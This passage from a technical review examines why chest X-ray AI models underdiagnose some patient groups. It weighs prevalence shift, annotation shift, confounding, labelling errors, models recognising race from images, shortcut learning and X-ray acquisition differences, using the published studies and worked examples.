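The first factor on the right is the evidence in the image, and the second comes from counting patients. If an X-ray image is five times as likely among healthy people as among ill people, the CheXpert figures give a 27% probability of "no finding" for a white woman over 40 and 57% for a Black woman under 40. Anyone who knows the share of healthy patients in each group can replace one group's second factor with another's, for example by reweighting the training data or choosing different thresholds.

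Annotation shift changes the relation itself. Let $h_g(x)$ be the true probability that a patient in group $g$ with image $x$ is healthy, and $m_g(x)$ the share of the ill ones whom doctors record as "no finding". The labels then follow

$$P(Y=1\mid x,g)=h_g(x)+m_g(x)\,[1-h_g(x)]$$

and the data reveal only the left-hand side. Suppose that 40% of the patients in a group who have a certain faint shadow carry the label "no finding". Perhaps 40% are healthy and the doctors missed nobody. Or perhaps 20% are healthy and the doctors missed a quarter of the rest. A million more X-rays with labels from the same doctors would not settle which is true. This is why Bernhardt and colleagues call new, reliable labels the most effective remedy for annotation shift, and possibly the only one.

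### Opposed error rates from a shared threshold

In the 2021 study, groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as evidence of selective bias. Bernhardt and colleagues reply that prevalence shift also produces this pattern when one threshold is used for all patients. The invented groups A and B in the first section showed the pattern because one group was assumed to have higher scores, which a difference in prevalence can explain.

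Suppose that every label is correct and that disease looks the same in two equally large groups. In one group, 7% of patients are healthy, as among white women over 40 in CheXpert, and in the other, 21% are, as among Black women under 40. The evidence in the image follows the same normal curves as for group A (mean 0 for ill patients, 2 for healthy ones, standard deviation 1), and the model uses it to accurately estimate the probability that each patient is healthy. The shared threshold that maximizes F1 is then about 34%.

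| | 7% healthy | 21% healthy |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Overdiagnosis rate | 48.5% | 25.2% |
| False discovery rate | 39.1% | 31.5% |

In this example, the group with more healthy people has more underdiagnosis, less overdiagnosis and more reliable all-clears, as the 2021 study found for women and younger patients. This pattern appears even though nobody in the example was mislabelled or neglected, so a combination of more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis is not evidence that annotation shift is the cause.

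The example depends on the model being able to tell the groups apart. A model that used only signs of disease would give the same score to the same evidence, and its error rates would be equal in both groups whatever the disease's prevalence in each. Networks can, however, identify patient groups from chest X-rays. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to recognise groups in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The networks reached an AUC of at least 0.98 for sex, 0.94 for white versus non-white patients, and 0.92 for patients over versus under 60.

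Prevalence probably explains the gaps between age bands better than those between racial groups. With the same curves and threshold, the shares of healthy patients among white and Black women under 40 (15% and 21%) give underdiagnosis rates of 6.2% and 9.2%. For white and Black women over 40, the rates are 2.5% and 3.4%. These gaps are much smaller than the one between the two groups in the table. The CheXpert figures apply directly to the 2021 study's results for age but only by analogy to its results for race, because the study compared racial groups only in MIMIC-CXR.

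The critics also took their prevalence figures from the same labels they distrust, which weakens their case. If 15% of young Black women in CheXpert truly had no finding, the same share as among young white women, doctors would only have to miss disease in 7% of those who had it for the recorded share with no finding to rise to 21%. A difference in recorded prevalence can therefore be the result of annotation shift. This is quite possible for differences between races within an age band, but hard to believe for differences between age groups, since young people really do have less chest disease.

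Comparing AUC and calibration across groups does not settle the dispute either. Zhang and colleagues found more underdiagnosis in Black than in white patients in MIMIC-CXR at a fixed threshold, but no significant difference in AUC or calibration error. In CheXpert, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports an AUC for "no finding" of 0.87 or 0.88 for every racial group and both sexes. These results would fit models that read everyone's X-rays equally well, with only the base rates differing, but a model that had learned to repeat doctors' missed diagnoses would score just as well on both measures, because the researchers calculated them from the doctors' labels.

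### Confounding by age and illness

In the second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) called on researchers to account for confounding when they assess algorithms for bias. A confounder is a third factor, linked to both the group and the outcome, that can create or hide a difference between groups.

Age is the obvious possible confounder. Black patients in CheXpert are on average eight years younger than white patients, and young patients have higher underdiagnosis rates, so part of any gap between Black and white patients would be due to age. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had set Medicare patients aside for this reason, but they did not adjust for age when comparing racial groups.

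A rough calculation suggests that age probably explains some of the gap in underdiagnosis between Black and white women, but nowhere near all of it. If patients are split into two age bands, the gap that age alone creates between two groups equals the difference in their share of young patients multiplied by the difference in underdiagnosis rates between young and old. In the 2020 models for MIMIC-CXR, the rates for Black and white women were almost 14 points apart. Yang and colleagues later found a difference of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest women in data from the same hospital, though with another kind of model. If the age difference were 20 points, the share of young women would have to be about 70 points higher among Black women than among white women to produce the whole gap.

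The mix of diseases is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports that in CheXpert, fluid around the lungs appears in 33% of scans from Black patients and 41% of scans from white patients, and an enlarged heart appears in 20% and 12%, respectively. The 2021 models were less likely to miss fluid around the lungs than disease in general, so its lower frequency among Black patients could by itself raise their underdiagnosis rate. Differences in severity could have a similar effect, but the labels do not record severity. Later researchers compared groups within the same hospital and age band, which removes some of this confounding.

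### When the test labels contain the doctors' misses

The 2021 study split its data at random, so any bias in its training labels is also in its test labels. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that such a test can make a biased model look fair, or a fair one biased.

In a hypothetical group of 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, doctors missed disease in 20 of the ill patients and recorded "no finding", so the labels show 80 ill patients and 120 healthy ones. The table compares three models.

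| Model | Apparent underdiagnosis | Apparent overdiagnosis | True underdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 of 80 | 20 of 120 (16.7%) | 0 of 100 |
| Copies the doctors | 0 of 80 | 0 of 120 | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Copies the doctors and misses 10 more | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 0 of 120 | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The perfect model appears to raise 20 false alarms, all for people who are really ill, while the model that repeats all the doctors' mistakes appears faultless. If doctors had overlooked nobody in a second group, the copying model's apparent error rates would show no gap between the groups, even though it missed a fifth of the ill patients in the first group and none in the second.

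The true gap is therefore larger than the one published in 2021 if doctors overlook more disease in a group and the models have learned to do the same. The third model's behavior resembles what Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call bias amplification, and its measured rate is less than half its true rate.

Bernhardt and colleagues, who criticise the 2021 study, say themselves that a fair model should show a lower underdiagnosis rate in a group whose disease doctors overlook. The reason is that doctors presumably overlook the faint cases. Suppose that 30 of every 100 ill patients have faint disease and that a fair model misses half of the faint cases in every group. If doctors missed nobody in a group, the model's apparent underdiagnosis rate there is 15%. If they missed 20 of the faint cases, 80 patients are on record as ill, 10 of them with faint disease. The model misses 5 of those 10, so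 its apparent rate is about 6%. The 2021 study found higher rates in the groups that doctors are thought to neglect, so overlooked disease in the test labels cannot on its own explain the result.

Mistakes in the opposite direction could inflate the gap. If the labelling software wrongly marks 10 of the 100 healthy patients as ill, a perfect model appears to miss 10 of the 110 patients labelled ill. The lymphoma patient's false pneumonia label was a mistake of this kind, though that patient was ill in another way. If the software makes such errors more often for women or Black patients, they account for part of the published gap.

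### The reply

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both letters in the same issue. According to *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist* (Lee, 2022), they agreed with several of the criticisms, in particular those about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training with biased data and the use of software to assign the "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that need to be dealt with before AI can be deployed in clinics.

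Those concessions weaken the claim that only selective bias could explain the pattern, but they don't change the error rates. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that a higher rate of missed disease might be just as harmful to patients whichever shift causes it. A hospital that used one of these models with its shared threshold would still miss more of the recorded disease in some groups than in others, and what it should do about that depends on the cause.

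### Do the labelling errors differ between groups?

Bernhardt and colleagues cited an F1 of 0.76 for "no finding" in CheXpert as a sign of substantial label noise. They also noted that a few wrong labels can shift the results for a small intersectional group. However, an overall F1 does not show whether errors are more common in some groups, or whether most are false positives or false negatives.

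The labelling errors seem to run mainly towards "healthy". In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists checked 1,000 reports that the Stanford labeller and another program had jointly processed. The software found 99.3% of the reports that truly had no finding, but only 70.0% of its "no finding" labels were correct, close to the 64.1% in Zhang and colleagues' Boston check. A perfect reader of the Boston reports would therefore appear to overdiagnose more than a third of the patients labelled "no finding", so the overdiagnosis rates for MIMIC-CXR are hard to trust as reported.

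The underdiagnosis rate is calculated among patients whom the labels list as ill, and label errors seem to distort it less. On the Boston figures given earlier (33% of studies labelled "no finding", 64.1% of those labels right, and a recall of 86.7%), about 5% of the studies listed as ill have no finding in the report. A reader who made no mistakes would therefore appear to have an underdiagnosis rate of about 5%, compared with 12% to 46% for the first models in the larger groups of race and sex. The recall figure comes from only 30 reports, so the true value could be a good deal higher or lower. Still, these errors would have to be very unevenly distributed across groups to create gaps as large as those between Black and white women.

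Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity, but they checked only reports with the "no finding" label. A later, broader test, *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024), compared four labelling programs with three radiologists' readings of 692 Boston reports, balanced by age, sex and race, and of 3,665 reports from Indiana University. The Stanford labeller got 90.2% of individual labels right in Boston and 92.6% in Indiana, while GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, got 91.6% and 94.3%. Each report has 14 labels, most of which are an easy "no". Error rates differed significantly by age for all the programs, with one exception in the Boston data. GPT-4's error rate was highest in patients between 60 and 80, at 8.3%, while the other three programs' rates were highest in patients over 80, at 15.8% on average.

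Both studies thus find the worst labels among the oldest patients. Zhang and colleagues also found that their models ranked the oldest patients worst. They suggest that poor labels may be partly responsible, though old people's other illnesses also make the reports harder for a human to read. But most of the models in the 2021 study underdiagnosed the young. If ill patients over 80 were falsely labelled "no finding", a good model would appear to overdiagnose the old, which fits half of the published pattern. A model that learned from those labels would also predict "no finding" more often for old patients, which would narrow the gap in underdiagnosis between young and old. So the labeller's known weakness doesn't explain why young patients fared worst.

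ChestX-ray14, where the pattern was reversed, may have worse labels than the other collections. Weng and colleagues kept one image per patient, and their models did consistently better when the researchers chose an image with disease instead of a random one, especially in ChestX-ray14. They took this as a sign that many "no finding" labels were false.

The mismatch between reports and images is a separate problem, and it also affects radiologists who label from reports. Jain and Smit (2021) tested VisualCheXbert, a program that reads a report and predicts what radiologists would see in the image. They compared its labels, and those of radiologists who had read the reports, with labels from other radiologists who had read the images. VisualCheXbert agreed with the image labels better than the radiologists reading reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in F1.

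### Looking for disease that doctors overlooked

Whether radiologists overlook more disease in some groups is a separate question from whether software misreads their reports. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that uncertain labels in CheXpert do not fall disproportionately on any group, and concluded that label noise is probably not a major cause of bias. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because uncertain labels mark findings that a radiologist noticed but hedged about, and do not capture disease that the radiologist overlooked.

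Zhang and colleagues took a better approach by comparing the models' scores with events outside the radiology report. For MIMIC-CXR patients X-rayed during a hospital stay, they looked at how long the stay lasted and whether the patient survived it. If doctors overlook more disease in Black patients and the models have learned to do the same, Black patients should die more often than white patients with the same "no finding" score.

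Death rates at a given score were broadly similar across ethnic groups, except that patients in the "other" category died more often. Death rates also differed somewhat by age. The similarity between Black and white patients is some evidence against a large annotation shift between them. But death in hospital is a crude test, since a small tumour that a radiologist overlooks rarely kills during the same stay. The test also assumes that equally ill patients in all groups are equally likely to die, which would not hold if the groups were treated unequally. Differences between age groups were larger for length of stay, but old people may stay longer for reasons unrelated to the X-ray.

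### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Nobody knows how much disease the doctors missed, but researchers can add labelling errors deliberately and measure the effect. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group, such as women or non-white patients, as healthy in the training data and left the test labels unchanged. The chest X-ray models became less accurate for that group, while accuracy for the other group mostly did not fall. The researchers found no significant loss with eye and skin images, where the networks could not identify the groups as easily.

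To illustrate the bias amplification described earlier, suppose a quarter of the ill patients in one group are mislabelled as healthy at random. If a patient in that group has a true probability $p$ of disease, a model that fits the labels predicts $0.75p$. At a threshold of one half, it flags only patients with $p$ above two thirds. It still catches obvious disease but clears everyone with $p$ between one half and two thirds, including people whose disease a doctor had recorded. The experiment shows that such a loss can happen at this rate of mislabelling, but not that doctors in Boston or Stanford overlooked nearly that many cases. Its supposedly clean labels also came from the same flawed collections.

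Wrong labels can also distort the choice of threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms, grouping patients by scanner manufacturer. For one manufacturer at a time, they changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of patients in the second-densest of four categories. They set a shared threshold at a false-positive rate of 10%.

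| Manufacturer with wrong labels | Share of images | Sensitivity, all labels correct | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and threshold choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |

The collapse for Hologic occurred because, after the relabelling, about a fifth of its "not dense" images actually showed dense tissue. The model still gave many of them high scores, which counted as false positives, so the threshold had to rise until it excluded more than half of them. For the two small groups, most of the harm came from training, and correcting the labels used to choose the threshold helped much less. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are a minority that a network can recognise, so the small groups are probably the closer parallel. But doctors' real errors need not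 resemble those introduced by the relabelling, and nobody has measured their size.

### The causal structure of dataset bias

Bernhardt and colleagues took their account of the shifts from Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, who argued that researchers need to know how a dataset came about before they can correct its biases. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, applied the idea to fairness. They describe an image as having two parts, signs of the disease ($X_Z$) and signs of the patient's group ($X_A$). A dataset is unbiased in their sense if, for someone who already knows the signs of disease, the signs of the group add nothing to the prediction of the label:

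$$P(Y\mid X_Z,X_A)=P(Y\mid X_Z)$$

The condition fails if the group affects how common the disease is (prevalence shift), how the disease looks (which they call presentation disparity) or how people label it (annotation shift). Presentation disparity was not on the 2022 list. In one of their examples, one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, so the same disease looks more advanced in its images. Something similar could explain the results for young patients. If doctors order chest X-rays for young people on slighter suspicion, the disease in those images will be milder and harder to see. A model might then be unable to detect it equally well in all groups, so a gap in performance does not by itself show that the algorithm is at fault.

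In each of the three cases, the influence of the group may be fair or unfair, and it is impossible to tell which from the data alone. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased clinic and asking whether the influence would still exist there. Old people would still have a higher rate of Alzheimer's disease, so a model should use that difference. Another of their examples, a difference in label quality between English and Spanish reports, would disappear. For fair influences, they recommend ordinary training, perhaps with the patient's group as an extra input. More data or rebalancing may help with an unfair difference in prevalence, while an unfair difference in labelling may require relabelling everything by one consistent rule.

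Applying this test to the 2021 result reveals a moral disagreement as well as a factual one. Young people would still have lower rates of disease in an unbiased clinic. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) describe the fairest model as the one that performs best once all unfair influences are removed. By that standard, a model that uses age accurately could be fair even if it wrongly labeled a larger share of sick young patients as healthy than of sick older patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues would object to such a model because they want equal underdiagnosis rates even where prevalence differs. For race and insurance, the facts are in doubt, since a higher share of "no finding" among Black or Medicaid patients could come from better health, different reasons for ordering X-rays, or disease that doctors overlooked.

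## From 2021: recognition of race in X-rays and the search for a mechanism

Several explanations of the underdiagnosis gap assume that a network can tell from an X-ray which group a patient belongs to. This was expected for sex and age, but radiologists generally believed that a chest X-ray does not reveal race. In July 2021, five months before the underdiagnosis study appeared, the preprint *Reading Race* (2021) reported that networks could recognise it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, including Seyyed-Kalantari, published the journal version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, in 2022.

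The team trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private dataset from Emory University in Atlanta, and tested each network on new patients from the same dataset and on the other datasets. The table gives selected AUCs, which measure how well a network distinguished one racial group from the other two.

| Trained on | Tested on | Asian | Black | White |
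|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.948 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Emory | MIMIC-CXR | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

The networks did nearly as well on X-rays from a hospital that wasn't in their training data, so they can't have relied mainly on one hospital's practices. They also recognised race in CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck, though less reliably. Yang and colleagues later asked three experienced radiologists, who had no training for the task, to judge race from 480 chest X-rays, and a model outperformed them.

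### The explanations that Gichoya and colleagues tested

The networks might be predicting race from traits associated with it, such as build or disease. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by trying to predict race from such traits alone, and by removing the traits from the images to see whether the networks could still predict race.

| Suspected trait | Basis of the prediction | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
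| Build | Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Several traits | Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Tissue brightness | Average brightness alone | 0.50 |
| Disease | Images labelled "no finding" | 0.95 |
| Bone density | Images with the brightest areas clipped | 0.95–0.96 |

(The last two rows are for recognising Black patients.)

The networks could also recognize race in cropped or degraded images. They usually did almost as well with a single tile from a three-by-three grid as with the whole X-ray. They did better than chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels, and they still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that developers probably cannot prevent a model from recognizing race by deleting part of the image.

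These tests rule out less than they seem to. Body mass index is a single number, while an X-ray shows where a patient carries fat and muscle, so build may still matter despite the index's AUC of 0.55. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with equal disease distributions also reached an AUC of only 0.75, which fits poorly with their other results. Matching may have left too few training images, but the paper's main text does not discuss the drop.

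### Readable, encoded and used

Gichoya and colleagues also wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. Their experiments did not test this, and they note that the study established no new disparities. Three claims need separate tests: that models can recognize race, that they use this ability, and that using it produces different outcomes.

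The weakest claim is that race can be read from an X-ray. Researchers test this by training a network on race labels and measuring its AUC, and the evidence for it is overwhelming. A stronger claim is that a network trained only to detect disease also encodes race. The usual test is to freeze that network, replace its final layer and train the new layer to predict race from the network's existing features. The strongest claim is that the disease model uses race, meaning that its disease scores would change if only the information about race changed, so testing it requires changing that information.

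A little algebra shows why a model can encode race without using it. A DenseNet-121 reduces each image $x$ to 1,024 numbers, $f(x)$, and its final layer computes a disease score $s=w\cdot f(x)+b$. The difference in average score between groups A and B is then

$$\bar s_A-\bar s_B=w\cdot(\bar f_A-\bar f_B)$$

A new final layer can predict race from a difference between the groups in any direction, but only a difference along $w$ changes the disease score. Suppose there were only two features, the disease score equaled the first, and the groups differed only in the second. A new layer could then predict race perfectly, even though the disease score would not depend on race.

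Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* and show how misleading the frozen-network test can be. They used CheXpert to run the test on four networks, two of which had never been trained on X-rays.

| Frozen network | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
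| Disease model, white patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Random, untrained weights | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs cannot have learned anything about race in X-rays, yet its features predicted race as well as the disease model's did. A high AUC on this test is therefore very weak evidence about what a model learned from its disease training. An AUC near 0.5 would be informative, because it would indicate that the model's features don't encode race and so the model can't be using it to predict disease.

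### Training on race and inspecting the features

Glocker and colleagues also trained a multitask network to predict disease, race and sex from the same features. If race were useful for detecting disease, supplying it should have improved detection, but the AUC for "no finding" in CheXpert was 0.86, against 0.87 for the ordinary model. However, the ordinary model would have had nothing to gain if it already used race. The researchers answer that new final layers predicted race much less well from the ordinary model's features, by about 0.17 in AUC, so that model could hardly have encoded race as strongly as the multitask network.

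Glocker and colleagues then examined the features directly using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions in which the features vary most. In the multitask network, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. In the ordinary disease model, race and sex formed no visible pattern, while young patients clustered towards "no finding". Statistical tests found a small difference between Black and white patients in the scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The researchers found no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their methods could miss a weak connection.

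The two models' error rates suggest that encoding race more strongly can widen the gap between groups at a shared threshold. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was 25% for Black patients and 19% for white patients with the ordinary model, and 27% and 18% with the multitask model. Sensitivity for effusion fell from 79% to 74% in Black patients and rose from 84% to 86% in white patients, while AUC barely changed. The evidence is weak because it compares only two networks, and the gaps did not clearly widen in CheXpert.

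### Comparing similar patients

In another experiment, Glocker and colleagues examined the underdiagnosis gap itself. They kept the same model but resampled the test images, drawing some more than once, until the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The table shows underdiagnosis rates at a shared threshold chosen to give 20% overall.

| Test set | White | Asian | Black |
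|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Most of the gap disappeared, which must be because the ill patients became more alike, in age or in the diseases they had. Prevalence shift cannot by itself explain the change, because the underdiagnosis rate counts only ill patients and so does not depend on the share of healthy patients in the test set. The smaller gap supports the confounding objection that Mukherjee and colleagues raised in 2022.

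The original gap is still the one that patients would face, since they do not arrive in matched groups. The matching also relied on the disputed labels. (The published confidence intervals are narrower after resampling than before, which cannot be right for the small groups, because drawing the same X-ray several times adds no patients.)

Resampling did not remove the gap for effusion. Sensitivity in the matched MIMIC-CXR test set was 80% for Black patients and 85% for white patients, and in CheXpert it was 72% and 78%. Age and prevalence do not account for these differences. Milder disease among Black patients remains a possible explanation.

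Glocker and colleagues also trained a model on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. It underdiagnosed 25% of Black and 19% of white patients, the same rates as the model trained on MIMIC-CXR. They take this as a sign that the gap comes from the make-up of the test set rather than from bias in the model. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if both models had learned the same bias from their hospitals' labels. The two datasets share a report labeller, and doctors at both hospitals may overlook similar disease.

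### Turning the encoding up and down

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested more directly whether models use demographic information such as age. They define a shortcut more narrowly than usual. Age predicts disease, so a model's use of it may be justified. They count that use as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

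Each network had one final layer for the disease and another for the patient's age. During training, the researchers multiplied the corrections passed back from the age layer to the shared features by a chosen factor. A positive factor made the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one made them encode it less. The researchers trained 125 models, using 25 factors with five random seeds each, and checked whether the models that encoded more age information also had more unequal error rates across ages.

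For effusion in ChestX-ray14, the rank correlation was weak, with a strength of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed some training images so that patients with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without, instead of three, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they matched the ages of the two groups, it was no longer significant. The results were similar for collapsed lung tissue and for a general "abnormal" label, which is roughly the opposite of "no finding".

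The same experiment shows that models can encode age about equally well but differ in how they use it. Among models that encoded age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on the age-matched data had almost equal error rates at all ages. In those trained on the skewed data, the odds of an error shifted by an average of 47% per decade of age. Measuring how well a model encodes age therefore could not have distinguished the fair models from the unfair ones.

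Brown and colleagues repeated the test for race, using a model that detects an enlarged heart in CheXpert. Models that encoded race more strongly had larger differences in error rates between Black and white patients, with a correlation of 0.47 across 123 models. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original. This is the best experimental evidence that a chest X-ray model can use race as a shortcut, but it is only indirectly relevant to underdiagnosis, because an enlarged heart is more common among Black patients in CheXpert and a model that relied on race would tend to overdiagnose them.

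The test gives a yes or no based on statistical significance, and does not measure how much harm a shortcut does. In a skin-disease model, the correlation between age encoding and unfairness in detecting acne was 0.18 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not responsible. In the original effusion data, a correlation that was only slightly stronger, at 0.22 (p = 0.016), was taken as evidence of a shortcut. The method also assumes that removing age or race information from the features leaves other information intact, but removing age information from the effusion model also reduced its overall performance.

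*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) also links encoding to fairness gaps, across more collections and attributes.

### Subtracting race from a model's features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used a different method and reached a different conclusion about race. They took the features of six frozen general-purpose models, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient attribute, and retrained the disease detector on the rest. The drop in AUC measures how much the detector depended on that attribute.

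| Attribute | AUC for predicting it | Drop in disease AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex best but hardly depended on it. They depended most on heart failure, presumably because it produces visible changes that overlap with the findings, although they encoded it less well than sex. Removing race reduced the average AUC gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070.

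This is weaker evidence about underdiagnosis than it looks. Kim and colleagues left out the "no finding" label and used AUC to measure the effect of removing race, which can miss a shift in scores like the one between the invented groups A and B. The subtraction also removed only the linear part of the signal, and a small neural network could still predict race from what remained, with an AUC of 0.91.

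### Female anatomy and chest drains

Breast tissue absorbs X-rays and can leave the lungs behind it underexposed, which might make disease harder for a model to detect in women. To test whether this explained the performance gap between the sexes, Weng and colleagues removed the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts, and retrained their models. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap did not close.

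Cropping is an imprecise test because it also removes the lower part of the lungs. But the cropping result, together with the earlier finding that pneumothorax classifiers performed better for men in ChestX-ray14 and for women in CheXpert, makes anatomy unlikely to be the main cause.

A follow-up, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), points instead to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. It compared pneumothorax scores in the same two collections by sex and by whether a drain was visible. Models were more likely to call patients without a drain negative, and they did worse on patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain yet, or a drain but no pneumothorax. Using the drain as a shortcut is harmful because untreated patients have the most to gain from detection. If drains were more common among men with pneumothorax in one collection and among women in the other, the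 advantage would switch between the sexes, as Weng and colleagues observed. This explanation for the switch is conjecture, and nobody has tested it by adding or removing drains in the images.

### How hospitals take and process the images

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Lotter connected the recognition of race to the underdiagnosis gap through the way hospitals take X-rays. In a frontal X-ray, the beam passes through the chest either from back to front (PA) or from front to back (AP). Hospitals generally prefer PA for patients who can walk and use AP for those who are immobile or critically ill (*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, 2026). AP images often have lower resolution and make the heart look larger. About 60% of the frontal images that Kim and colleagues used from MIMIC-CXR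 were AP views from portable machines.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises Lotter's work as showing that the X-ray view is a major contributor to the recognition of race. According to *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of medical images in words, differences in how hospitals acquire the images make some racial groups look less abnormal, and models then overlook their disease.

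A disease model can easily learn that PA views tend to come from healthier people and give them higher "no finding" scores. At a shared threshold, it will then miss more of the ill patients who were well enough to stand. A group with more PA views will therefore be underdiagnosed more often, even if the model never uses race. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are on average five years younger than white patients and have "no finding" more often (38% of images against 29%), so more of them may well have been able to stand for the X-ray.

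Lotter reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each view. This requires no retraining and, unlike setting thresholds for each patient group, no information about race. Because the change narrowed the gap without using race, differences in view must have been causing part of it.

How much such a remedy can achieve depends on two differences. Let $v_g$ be the share of ill patients in group $g$ with a PA view, and $u_{PA}$ and $u_{AP}$ the underdiagnosis rates in the two views. If those rates are the same for every group, the gap that view alone creates is

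$$(v_A-v_B)\,(u_{PA}-u_{AP})$$

Differences between the two views could produce the whole 6-point gap that Glocker and colleagues found between Black and white patients in MIMIC-CXR only if both underdiagnosis rates differed greatly between the views and the share of PA views differed greatly between the groups. For example, a 20-point difference in underdiagnosis and a 30-point difference in the share of PA views would be enough. Thresholds that give the two views equal underdiagnosis rates remove the part of the gap that comes from the views, but leave any difference between racial groups within the same view.

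The view also partly reflects how ill the patient seemed, so Lotter's explanation overlaps with prevalence shift and with the differences in age and disease that Glocker and colleagues removed by resampling. These effects should not be added together as if they had separate causes. Raising the threshold for PA views will also make the model wrongly flag more of the healthy people in them.

### Race in the grey values

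Image processing could also cause group differences, because it determines the shade of grey each part of the body receives. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tried to predict race from the percentage of pixels with each grey value, without using the pixels' positions. They used 298,827 X-rays from three academic health centres and MIMIC-CXR.

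Their main result is an AUC of 0.772 for telling Black patients from all others, using a model built of decision trees. This figure may be a misprint. The results list an accuracy of 68.5% and an AUC of 0.772 for the trees, but an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684 for a neural network on the same task, so the trees' two figures may have been swapped. The trees' AUC for telling Black from white patients was 0.704. Grey values alone therefore carry some information about race, though far less than the full image, for which the AUC was 0.99.

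When Burns and colleagues also restricted the data to one model of X-ray machine at a fixed voltage and within a narrow range of exposure, networks trained on full images still reached 0.99. The machine was a mobile unit, which hospitals mostly use at the bedside for AP views, so differences in view are unlikely to explain that result. Acquisition may influence which cues a network relies on, but a network can evidently recognise race without differences in machine, voltage or view. It is still unknown which cues it then uses. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the grey values themselves partly reflect body build.

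*RadDiff* makes the stronger claim that non-biological factors largely drive the recognition of race. Its evidence comes from a network trained on 15,000 X-rays, split equally among white, Asian and Black patients. The paper describes how X-rays of white and Asian patients differed, using only patients whose race the network had predicted with more than 95% confidence. These differences can suggest cues to investigate, but the network may not rely on them. The claim also conflicts with the near-perfect recognition that Burns and colleagues found in X-rays from a single model of machine.

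### Cropping, masking and contrast

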